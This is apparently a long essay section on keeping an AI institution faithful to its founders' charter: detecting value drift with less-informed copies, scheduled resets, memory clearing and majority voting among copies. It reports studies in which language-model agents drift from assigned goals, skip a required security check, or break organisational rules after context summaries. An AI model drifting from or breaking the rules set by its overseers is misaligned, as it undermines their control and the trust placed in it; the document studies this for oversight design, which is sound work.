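Finnveden and colleagues give three reasons to suspect that new information has changed an AI's values and not just its beliefs. The most obvious is that the informed version's wishes conflict with values the original version stated so clearly that any sensible listener would see the contradiction. If the enforcer started building nuclear weapons to intimidate the three companies, a fresh reference copy would need almost no briefing to object. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose no special procedure for this case beyond supervision by less-informed copies.

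This works only for matters the founders stated clearly. The charter covers devices "built to kill", and engineers built the blood machines to heal, so neither taking them over nor leaving them alone plainly contradicts it. Very clear rules can also cause false alarms. If the charter forbids every nuclear explosion, an enforcer that permits one to deflect an asteroid has broken the founders' rule but probably hasn't acted against their values.

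Drift may also show when a less-informed copy is given a short, faithful summary of what an informed copy wants or how it reasoned, and is confident that the informed copy has broken a rule the less-informed one never wanted broken. To look for this, the institution would have less-informed copies supervise and question informed ones. It could also use limited AI systems to search for accurate summaries that would make a less-informed copy object.

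For the enforcer, such a summary could simply be "It wants the power to stop the heart of everyone alive." This is accurate, and the founders wrote the charter to keep anyone from having that kind of power. If a slightly longer summary added that three companies already have the power and that one has threatened to use it, the copy might approve. Similarly, someone who had never heard of anaesthesia might be horrified to learn that surgeons cut open unconscious people, but calm down after a few more sentences of explanation.

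A search for decisions with alarming summaries will therefore turn up many innocent ones. The copy can ask questions to identify these, but each answer makes it a little less like the uninformed copy whose reaction was supposed to be the test. The procedure is most useful for rules that the founders wanted kept whatever the circumstances, because then no missing detail could excuse a breach. If they wrote "no one, including this institution, may ever hold the means to kill a million people", the copy can condemn the takeover from the short summary alone, but if they only wanted to minimise the risk of mass killing, it needs the details. The founders would have to decide in advance which rules were absolute.

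The remaining sign is a verdict that depends on something that should not matter, such as the order in which the judge hears the arguments. The judges themselves decide what should not matter. For a high-stakes decision, the institution would brief many reference copies differently, as it would any judge copies, and vary the order in which they see the evidence. The copies would then compare their views. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all.

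Suppose some copies hear first about the company's threat, and others hear first how many lives the machines save. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second favour a takeover, the institution would need roughly 100 copies in each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. An institution that can copy its judges can easily run that many, but a panel of ten would probably be too small to detect the difference.

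The institution would then know that the order affects the verdict, but not which verdict is faithful to the charter. Perhaps neither group has drifted, and the founders' values don't decide the case. Agreement regardless of order is reassuring only if the briefings also differ in other ways. If every summary comes from the same archive and leaves out the same fact, the copies may all reach the same wrong verdict.

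Discussion among the copies also affects what they think. When Geng and colleagues had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25%. The debates were more combative than a discussion among judges needs to be, because each model had to take a side and try to convince the other. Still, the institution would do well to record each copy's verdict before discussion begins, so that it can tell whether the copies reached the same conclusion separately or talked one another into it.

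### When the founders' concepts stop fitting

Besides making a rule hard to apply, new facts can make the founders' concepts ambiguous. Suppose people in our example learn to store their minds and restore them in new bodies. A bomb destroys a city of a million people, and the next morning all of them wake up elsewhere, missing a day's memories. The charter forbids devices that kill large numbers of people, but it is unclear whether this bomb killed anyone. For the founders, the destruction of a body and the permanent end of a person always happened together, so they never had to say which one they meant by "kill".

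de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains and how it behaves. If the agent's goal refers to things in that model and the agent then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. De Blanc imagines an agent with a background in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. Finnveden and colleagues cite the paper and consider shifts in meaning an especially difficult source of drift.

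De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. For each state s of the new model, the translation gives a probability φ(r|s) that it corresponds to state r of the old one. The value of the new state is then the average value of its old counterparts:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r|s) · U_old(r).

To find φ, a program searches for translations in both directions that let each model best reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will see. It measures the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which researchers also use to compare a retrained model with its original.

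De Blanc tried this on an agent that thought it was in a corridor with four squares and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovered that the corridor had five squares. The program matched the two ends with the old ends, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It divided the middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

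The goal survived because the right-hand end looks the same in both models. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would have given that square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The agent would then have placed some value on a square that was not part of the original goal. "Killing" in a world with restorable minds is more like the middle square than the end of the corridor, because the old concept only partly fits the new event.

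De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and would take too much computation for large models. De Blanc also considers defining the goal by what the agent perceives, since its senses stay the same when its theories change, but rejects this because perceptions are only a stand-in for what the designers care about, and the agent might manipulate them.

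A stored mind has an advantage over a formula here because it can consider what the founders feared about killing. It might remember that they talked mostly about grief and lost futures, and conclude that the bomb was an outrage but not a mass killing. Another copy might remember how often they spoke of the right to be safe from attack, and conclude the opposite. Both would be faithful to the founders, who never answered the question. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a central judge decide such cases and the rest of the institution follow the decision. This keeps the institution consistent, but the new rule comes partly from the judge and not only from the founders.

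### Refusing to think further

If a question keeps dividing the copies or making the supervisors think that the informed version has drifted, the institution could, as a last resort, keep its systems away from that question. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument. If a decision can't wait, the institution could choose an option that is less than ideal but certainly not catastrophic. By stopping philosophical reflection, it could preserve even values that such reflection would show to be incoherent.

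The blood machines show why there may be no safe option. If the enforcer bans them, everyone who depends on them dies. If it leaves them alone, a company could kill millions. If it takes them over, the institution itself holds a weapon of mass destruction. The enforcer could have avoided the dilemma by stopping medical research two centuries earlier, but then everyone the machines saved would have died.

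A critic in the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* questioned whether an institution could stop philosophy while letting technology continue, because using a new technology safely often means answering philosophical questions. The enforcer, for example, can't decide what to do about the blood machines without deciding what a weapon is. If the critic is right, an institution that wants to avoid philosophy will also have to give up a good deal of technology. Finnveden and colleagues accept that halting technology too early could prevent an institution from leaving Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

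Stopping also depends on having no outside rivals. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

The same critic described a case that would probably get past all three tests. A civilisation has fixed the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible, and it produces pleasure by arranging matter in a particular way. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a new arrangement that seems twice as efficient. But the argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AI systems share, and the new arrangement produces something other than pleasure. The change is meant to produce more pleasure, which is what the founders wanted, so it doesn't appear to contradict their goal. A fresh copy would welcome the summary, and if the flaw is strong enough, the order of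 the evidence would make no difference. The civilisation could fix the original arrangement as its goal instead, but that arrangement might itself be flawed or very inefficient.

Finnveden replied that a civilisation that wants to keep thinking can repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review it. He guessed that competent civilisations that aimed to get things right would probably succeed, at least where there is a right answer, but he was more pessimistic about those strongly attached to their current views.

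### Should the values be able to change?

So far we have taken the founders' values as the standard and let learning change only how the institution applies them. But founders may be wrong, and Finnveden and colleagues warn that their own methods would suppress changes that come from reflection as well as unwanted drift. They think it could be good to make an institution resist all changes except those from a few sources its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. If the enforcer's charter let member states amend it, taking over the blood machines after a proper vote would be a legitimate change, but an enforcer that did so on its own initiative would have to justify it under the existing rules. The institution would still need audits to protect the voting procedure.

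If institutions keep reflecting, their different starting points may matter less than the rest of *AGI and Lock-in* suggests. The paper concedes that philosophically ambitious institutions might all end up behaving in much the same way, either because there are moral truths for them to discover or because agents who reason alike have grounds to cooperate even when they are too far apart to communicate. If they did, the paper's claim that many different sets of values could be made stable would hold only for institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions. An institution that reset every AI system that came to disagree with the original would then keep discarding the same moral discovery. But agreement alone wouldn't prove that the systems had discovered a truth, since a shared flaw in their reasoning could also lead them to the same conclusion.

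In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that outside safeguards can keep an AGI's goals stable. Goertzel expects the adaptable parts of a system to find ways around any fixed part. Human goals are also ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of them may be inconsistent. Goertzel also does not trust AI guardians, because they are only as reliable as their own motives. Goertzel supports these doubts with arguments rather than experiments, and calls the conclusion a "strong feeling". The argument about fixed parts applies less to a full reset, which restores the adaptable parts too.

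The paper's alternative is to give the AGI goals about how its goals may change. Under *goal stability* its main goals settle down and stay nearly fixed. Under *moderated goal evolution* they can keep changing, but only gradually. For goal stability, Goertzel relies on a theorem about repeated changes that bring any two starting points closer together. If F is one round of self-revision and d measures the distance between two states of the system, the condition is

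d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y), with c < 1.

If c is 0.9, for example, 20 rounds reduce any initial difference to at most about 12% of its original size. Repeated revision then leads to the same end point from every starting point. Founders who relied on this would have to choose the revision procedure very carefully, because it alone would determine the final goals.

Moderated evolution gives observers time to notice a change and object to it. However, it limits only how fast a goal changes, so after ten thousand years the goal could end up almost anywhere. Goertzel suggests combining the two approaches, with a system letting its goals evolve when this seems manageable and holding them steady when things are too uncertain. Goertzel's proofs are only sketches, and he does not expect absolute guarantees.

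In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) would leave decisions about purposes to people, who must answer to those affected. Törnberg argues that institutions rarely work exactly as their designers intended, so they need ways to criticise past judgments and revise their rules. In his main example, a scientific journal run for AI researchers, a paper stays in the record but its standing can change as others test it. The enforcer's rulings could work the same way. A ruling on the blood machines would stand until someone successfully challenged it, and later judges could see which other rulings depended on it. Törnberg presents these principles as proposals to test. He adds that experiments could show whether AI systems keep to the purposes people set, but not whether those purposes are legitimate.

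Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, sees rigidity itself as the danger. It points out that even North Korea's regime changed somewhat with each new leader, whereas software could keep a regime exactly as it was. The group proposes deliberately making a dangerous AI ruler less stable, for example by adding random noise to its weights, limiting its lifespan or restarting it regularly. The noise would probably make the system worse at everything, including useful work, and the group doesn't expect regular restarts to work on a system that can redesign itself.

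The group's reason for recommending restarts is therefore the opposite of Finnveden and colleagues'. It expects a restarted ruler to have goals and values that no longer match the world, and hopes that others could use the interruption to end the ruler's control. The enforcer would be in a similar position after a reset to its founding state. It would know how to count nuclear warheads, but would have to relearn why anyone should worry about the machines in people's blood.

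## How often would instances have to be reset, and what would a reset leave behind?

An audit can leave the trustees of the scholarship fund unsure whether a reader has drifted or has learned something true. With scheduled resets, they don't have to decide. Finnveden and colleagues call it trivial to reset a digital mind as often as needed. Frequent resets give an instance less time to drift. They also make testing easier, because if the fund resets its readers every month, testers have to simulate only one month of notes instead of forty years. Finnveden and colleagues say such resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds, and perhaps for AI systems too, but they don't pursue the point.

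The trustees still have to choose how often to reset the readers and what exactly to restore.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a faithful reader has the same small chance r of drifting on any day, however long it has been at work, and a drifted reader stays drifted until its next reset. The chance that a reader is still faithful t days after a reset is e^(−rt), so the chance that it has drifted is 1 − e^(−rt). If the trustees reset it every T days, the average share of its time that it spends drifted is

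(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−rt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT).

When rT is small, this is roughly rT/2, because a reader that drifts will do so about halfway through the interval on average.

If the drift rate r is 0.001 per day, readers spend about 0.5% of their time drifted with a reset every 10 days, and 4.8% with a reset every 100 days. Without resets, 63% of the readers will have drifted after 1,000 days and 97% after ten years. The trustees can also decide what share of drifted time, s, they will accept, and then set the number of days between resets to T ≈ 2s/r. To keep s down to 0.1%, they would have to reset the readers every two days.

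To use the formula, the trustees need to know r. They could let 100 readers work for 30 days and audit them all at the end. If none has drifted, the fund has 3,000 reader-days without drift, and the trustees can be 95% confident that r is below 3/3,000, or 0.001 per day. This assumes the audit would have caught any drift, and the bound applies only to a reader's first 30 days of work.

The formula also assumes that a reader is either faithful or not. If a reader's preferences instead drift at a steady rate of v per day, and the fund can tolerate a deviation of up to d, the trustees can prevent harmful drift altogether by resetting the reader at intervals shorter than d/v days, provided somebody has measured v.

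### A clock that needed restarting

In 1991 the Patriot, an American air-defence system, had a steady, measurable drift of this kind. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced a fatal failure to the way the system kept time. The system's computer counted tenths of a second from the moment soldiers switched it on, and lost a little precision when it converted the count for use in its calculations, because its registers held only 24 bits. The error grew in proportion to the running time.

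The Patriot used the time to predict where an incoming missile would appear next, and its radar then searched only that region. After 8 hours of running, the region had shifted by 20%, or about 55 metres for a Scud missile. After about 20 hours, the shift reached 50% and the system could no longer track the target.

Restarting the computer set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so a restart every 8 hours would have taken up about 0.3% of the operating time. On 11 February 1991 the Army received Israeli data showing the shift after 8 hours, and could have worked out the 20-hour limit by proportion. It prepared a software correction but didn't calculate the limit, because officials assumed that no one ran the system for that long. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but didn't say how long that was.

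Four days later, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours, and its radar was searching 687 metres from the correct spot. The battery failed to engage a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers the day before the corrected software arrived.

The Americans had little data of their own because the Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach external ones for fear of causing a shutdown. An AI institution that skips audits because they interrupt its work could also end up with little data. Its task would be harder than the Army's, because the Patriot's error had one cause, grew at a constant rate, could be measured in metres and was completely removed by a restart.

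### Planned restarts in ordinary software

Software engineers have studied how to schedule restarts since the 1990s. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) defined rejuvenation as ending a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. For a server meant to run forever, they suggested doing this when it is least busy.

Programs can deteriorate with use even though their code stays the same. In *Software Rejuvenation*, Trivedi and Vaidyanathan list causes such as memory that a program never releases, corrupted data, and accumulated rounding errors, as in the Patriot missile system. AT&T used planned restarts in its billing software, and the Apache web server replaces its working processes after they have handled a certain number of requests. Groups of linked computers have either restarted one machine after another at fixed intervals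 or monitored each machine to predict when it would need a restart.

The fund could stagger its resets in the same way, so that some experienced readers are always at work. Predicting when a reset is needed would be harder than it is for a server, where measurements show that memory is running out. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as emerging gradually from actions that each look plausible, which makes it hard to detect and correct in real time. Resetting on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on detecting drift first.

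It may also be better to schedule resets by work done than by days. Andrzejak and Silva (2007), in *Deterministic Models of Software Aging and Optimal Rejuvenation Schedules*, studied servers whose performance falls with the amount of work done since the last restart, such as the number of requests served. The fund could likewise reset a reader after a fixed number of applications or pages of notes. There is some reason to count notes, because the office assistants tested by Al-Tawaha and colleagues committed more violations as their memory grew.

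In the models that Trivedi and Vaidyanathan review, the best restart schedule depends on how a program's failure rate changes as it runs. If the rate rises, the best interval may lie somewhere between restarting constantly and never restarting. If it falls, one of those extremes is best. If it stays constant, so that the program is as likely to crash in its first hour as in its hundredth, planned restarts don't help.

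When a program crashes, people notice and restart it, but an AI reader that has drifted keeps reading applications. Resets therefore help even if the drift rate is constant, because they end drift that nobody has noticed.

Frequent resets help much more if the risk of drift rises with time since the last reset. If the daily risk is kt after t days, the chance of having drifted by day t is about kt²/2. With a reset every T days, the average share of time spent drifted is about kT²/6. If the risk reaches 0.001 per day on day 100, instances spend about 1.6% of their time drifted with a reset every 100 days and less than 0.02% with a reset every 10 days. Resetting ten times as often therefore cuts the time spent drifted by a factor of about a hundred, compared with about ten when the risk is constant.

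Some faults come back after every restart because the same input always triggers them. Others depend on passing conditions, such as the exact timing of two events, and a restart often cures these. In a study of Tandem computers, 70% of failures were of this second kind. But if a certain sort of application reliably turns an AI reader against poor applicants, it will happen again after a reset when the next such application arrives.

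### How fast do language-model agents drift?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made an early attempt to measure goal drift in language-model agents. Each agent managed investments for an imaginary firm in a simulation with three-month steps. Its instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available shares served one goal or the other, so the team could measure an agent's drift from its purchases. If an agent put 80% of its budget into shares that served its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

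The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. In one experiment, agents were told either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and received news and emails arguing for the other goal over 30 steps. Drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told simply to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. The scores fell sharply when the instructions called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", so some of the apparent drift may have been uncertainty about what the firm wanted.

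In another experiment, the agents had instructions to pursue profit for a while and then switch to reducing emissions. All four did worse after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini already drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell a few of the old ones. The agents were generally worse at selling the wrong shares than at buying the right ones.

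Models have improved a great deal since then. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the profit experiment with GPT-4o mini and newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. They scored the state of the portfolio at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 · (B_goal − B_other)/B_total,

where B_goal is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, B_other is the money in the other shares, and B_total is the whole budget. The score is 0 if all the money is in the right shares and 1 if all of it is in the wrong ones. Apart from small fluctuations, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at 0 for all 30 steps.

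Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, so the results can't show how today's agents would do. Even for the models tested, the experiment is too short to determine how often to reset instances. Ten runs of 30 steps without drift put the drift rate below about 1% per step, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, an institution would have to reset its instances after every step to keep the time they spend drifted to 0.5%. To show that resetting every 1,000 steps would meet the same limit, it would need about 300,000 steps without drift.

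The rate also depends heavily on the situation. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. In one test, the rule required the agents to skip a security check to make a payment service faster, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more often over time, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 did so in only one run. When the rule favoured security and the comments contained arguments for speed, the agents showed little drift.

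An institution that wants its staff to follow a charter should worry that the agents followed a rule at first and gradually abandoned it, even if many people would sympathise with an agent that insists on a security check. The agents probably learned to value security in training, so a reset to the same weights would restore the tendency that the comments appealed to, and the comments would still be in the files. Saebo and colleagues didn't test resets, which might have kept violations at their low starting level for a while without removing the pressure to break the rule.

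A fixed reset schedule works poorly when the rate of drift changes this much. Suppose a crisis raises an instance's risk of drifting to 0.1 per hour. About half of the instances handling it will have drifted after seven hours, long before a reset due in ten days. The average over the year might still look acceptable, even though the instances drifted while making the most important decisions. The institution would do better to reset them every hour during a crisis and again when it ends.

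An agent may also go wrong without any obvious build-up. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context was. They were failures of competence, not necessarily of values, but they suggest that capping the length of runs would not make them safe.

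### What a reset has to clear

Even a well-timed reset fails if the drift survives somewhere the reset doesn't clear. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent's memory into four parts: its current context, a store that lasts for one session, a long-term store, and the procedures it has learned for using its tools. An institution also has to consider the weights and everything its staff have written or done elsewhere.

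| Where drift may remain | Does a fresh context remove it? | What the institution would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | Yes | Check what the new instance reads first |
| Notes for one session | Only if the session's store ends too | Close the session and empty the store |
| Long-term memory | No | Delete it or restore a tested version |
| Learned procedures | No | Restore the tested procedures |
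| Changed weights | No | Reload the reference weights and check their hash |
| Case files, emails and comments | No | Review them or limit what the new instance can read |
| Results of earlier decisions | No | Decide which ones to reverse |

The institution can restore most of the instance's own parts from the archive. Records kept elsewhere are harder to deal with because they are part of the institution's work and other staff may need them. If the drifted scholarship reader has written guidance for its colleagues, resetting the reader won't change what they have read. Finnveden and colleagues note a similar problem with testers, who may drift when they read the same material as the instance they are testing. If some testers suspect this has happened, the institution would reset both the instance and its testers.

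Clearing everything would also end any secret arrangement that copies had kept in their memories, but the institution would lose everything useful they had learned. It would therefore be strongly tempted to let the fresh instance read its predecessor's records.

### Taking over from a drifted predecessor

Menon and colleagues tested what happens when a model takes over such a record. They took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted away from maximising profit and gave the whole history to another model, which then managed the investments for ten more steps, still under instructions to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had both kept to the goal when they started from scratch, but with this history they continued the drift and generally made it worse.

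Models that reasoned at length before acting did better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still often failed to correct the portfolio, even though they appeared to recognise the right goal. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. After a longer history that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to a score of 0 within ten steps. Most of the others bought the right shares with new money but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. A reset scholarship reader might likewise judge new applicants fairly but renew every award its predecessor had wrongly made.

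A model's own past actions can also mislead it. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the team changed the model's instructions to call for lower emissions. The ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The test resembles a reset that restores the standing instructions but leaves the record unchanged, and the result is consistent with Tallam's test of a partial reset.

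Earlier experiments by Arike and colleagues suggest why a record has this effect. When they replaced the profit phase with a single word fragment repeated to the same length, the agents drifted much less, so length alone was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' own past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to continue the pattern of their apparent past behavior. The team calls this evidence only suggestive because most correlations were not statistically significant.

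Models do not always inherit drift from a history they take over. Menon and colleagues also had the models order a queue in a simulated emergency room. The instructions gave priority to insured patients, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first. When the models took over GPT-4o mini's history in this task, only Qwen3-235B showed much lasting drift. The researchers think that sorting a queue may be less confusing than managing a portfolio. Their trading result is also based on one particular drifted history and varied a good deal between runs.

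The basic formula can show how much inheritance would matter. Let p be the chance that a drifted reader's successor takes over the drift from the record. Drift then lasts for about half an interval, plus p/(1 − p) further intervals on average, so the share of time spent drifted is roughly

rT · (1/2 + p/(1 − p)),

as long as the result is small. With r = 0.001 per day and a reset every 10 days, the share rises from 0.5% without inheritance to about 1.5% if p is one half, and to about 9% if p is 0.9. If every successor inherits the drift, all the readers eventually drift, however often the trustees reset them. The formula treats each reset as a new throw of the dice, but a record that has misled one successor will probably mislead the next, so the true figures could be worse.

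### Summaries and untouched logs

The trustees might give the new reader a short summary instead of the full record. Many current agents already work this way. When their context gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which amounts to a partial reset.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that such summaries can delete the rules an agent is supposed to follow. In one of nine tasks, a company rule forbade sending email to outsiders. The agent did a long stretch of routine work, the software summarised its history, and someone then asked the agent to email an outside lawyer. While the rules were in view, none of the seven models broke them. After one summary, the models broke them in 30% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

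In 81 cases that Chen examined more closely, the agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but they broke 40% of those it left out. The results depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 seemed unaffected when it summarised its own work, but it broke the rules in 53% of cases when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation and by 6 for general safety rules that models learn in training, so an institution with an unusual charter would be at greater risk.

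This particular fault is simple to fix. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which the software does not summarise. Adding the rule again after every summary brought violations back to zero and took about 47 tokens. An institution can therefore protect a short charter fairly easily during a partial reset, but it would need to do more to preserve the founders' unwritten understanding of the charter.

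Repeated summarizing can also distort the facts. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, imagine a user who likes mildly spicy food. After several rewritings, the agent's notes record that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent recommends a dish too spicy for the user to eat. The researchers propose keeping a permanent log of the original observations and regularly correcting the working memory against it. If each rewriting adds an error of at most ε, the total after M rewritings could reach Mε. Correcting the memory every N rewritings limits the total to about Nε, plus any error the correction leaves behind, however long the agent runs.

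This applies the logic of the reset interval to memory, except that the agent keeps what it has learned. Lam and colleagues have not tested it, and their proof assumes that each correction works. The scheme would protect the fund from notes that had become false. But the scholarship reader's dropout notes were accurate, so checking them against the log would find nothing to correct.

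## When does a majority vote among copies cancel out drift?

A second reader who had handled other cases would not have the dropout notes, and would probably still favour the applicants the founders wanted to help. Finnveden and colleagues want to use such differences by having many systems with slightly different backgrounds vote independently. This should remove drift that is effectively random, meaning it affects only some of the voters or pushes them in different directions.

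### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, studied how often a majority is right. His theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it has two conditions. Each voter must have the same probability p of being right, and p must be above one half. The voters' errors must also be independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. With an odd number n of voters, the majority is then right with probability

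P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. P rises as voters join and approaches 1.

Suppose 11 readers vote on an application, and each has an independent 0.1 chance of having drifted. Assume that every drifted reader votes the wrong way and every faithful one the right way. The panel then decides wrongly only if at least six readers have drifted. The chance of exactly six is 462 · 0.1⁶ · 0.9⁵, or about 0.00027, and including seven or more brings the total to about 0.0003. The panel therefore goes wrong about one time in 3,400, compared with one time in ten for a single reader.

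If p is below one half, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. At the drift rate of 0.001 per day used earlier, 63% of readers will have drifted after 1,000 days without a reset. A panel of 11 such readers would have a drifted majority 82% of the time, so the fund would do better to pick one reader at random.

Voting therefore depends on resets, and it multiplies their benefit. At the same drift rate, readers spend about 10% of their time drifted if the fund resets them every 215 days, and 4.8% if it resets them every 100 days. The shorter interval cuts the chance of a drifted majority from 3 in 10,000 to about 5 in a million. These figures assume the fund staggers the resets. If it reset all 11 readers on the same day every 215 days, the chance of a drifted majority would climb to about 1% just before the next reset.

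The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who are usually right may still be usually wrong about some kinds of case, such as a trial where a lying witness seems honest. If each reader saw through a skilfully forged school letter only 30% of the time, a majority vote among 11 readers would get such a case right only 8% of the time.

### How many votes should an action need?

An institution can require more than a simple majority. Suppose the enforcer of the weapons ban puts each proposed use of force to a vote among 11 copies, each again with a 0.1 chance of drift.

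| Yes votes needed | Chance that drifted copies can force a bad action | Chance that drifted copies can block a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 1 in 100 billion |
| 6 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 1 in 800,000 | 1.9% |
| 9 | 1 in 22 million | 9% |
| 11 | 1 in 100 billion | 69% |

If a single dissenting copy can block an action, bad actions almost never get through. But 69% of panels contain at least one drifted copy, which can veto good actions, so the enforcer would be deadlocked most of the time.

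Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, choose the threshold by weighing the two errors. They minimise

P(rejecting a good proposal) + κ · P(accepting a bad one),

where κ reflects how much more a wrongful acceptance costs than a wrongful rejection, and how common bad proposals are compared with good ones. For the 11 copies, requiring seven votes instead of six is worthwhile once κ exceeds 9, and requiring eight once it exceeds 729. Requiring all 11 instead of ten is worthwhile only if κ exceeds 9⁹, or about 387 million. Each extra vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a lone dissenter against ten is almost certainly mistaken. Founders who still insist on unanimity must either fear a wrongful act enormously or doubt that the errors are independent.

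Li and Hai tested the approach on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Setting the approval threshold according to the loss from each kind of error, while treating the models' errors as independent, reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Accounting for shared errors increased the reduction to 16%.

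*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) shows the same trade-off in identifying members of the public in recordings of council meetings. When two classifiers had to agree, 93% of the speakers they picked were members of the public, the highest precision of any method. Accepting a yes from either of two classifiers found the largest share of the public speakers, 85%, while a majority vote among three gave the best balance between precision and coverage.

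For scholarships, a simple majority is probably enough, since either error hurts one applicant and the fund can reconsider. An irreversible step, such as amending the charter or destroying a factory, justifies requiring eight or nine votes. A short pause for review does little harm, so one copy could have the power to order it, though the institution would have to accept many needless pauses. A high threshold is safe only when it is safe to do nothing. If one of the three companies is about to send a lethal update to everyone's blood machines, an enforcer that can't get enough votes to act fails the founders as badly as one that acts recklessly.

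An institution that votes should also expect dissent. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how often a panel of independent, competent advisers splits with at least two votes on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but the panel splits in about 61%. With 11 advisers, it splits in about 30%. One split vote is therefore no reason to suspect that voting has failed. A copy that keeps dissenting in the same direction is a better candidate for an audit.

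### More than two options

With several options, the institution could adopt whichever gets the most votes, even without a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the jury theorem still holds for large groups if each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. Each voter's chance of being right can then be below one half. If six of 11 copies have drifted but split evenly among three wrong options, each wrong option gets two votes and the five faithful copies still win.

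When correct copies are in the minority, they lose the vote if the wrong copies all agree, but they can win if the wrong votes scatter. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) compared two language models on a task built from sets of sixteen words. The larger model was right about 11 percentage points more often on a single try. But when each model answered 16 times and the most common answer won, the larger model did 20 points worse, because its wrong answers tended to coincide.

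Copies may also rank the options in ways that leave no clear winner. Suppose the enforcer's copies are choosing whether to take over the blood machines, ban them or leave them alone. Four copies rank the options in that order. Four others rank banning first, leaving alone second and taking over last. The remaining three rank leaving alone first, taking over second and banning last. Taking over beats banning by 7 votes to 4, banning beats leaving alone by 8 to 3, and leaving alone beats taking over by 7 to 4. If the copies vote on two options at a time, whoever chooses the order of the votes can bring about any of the three results, so the founders would need to fix the voting procedure in advance.

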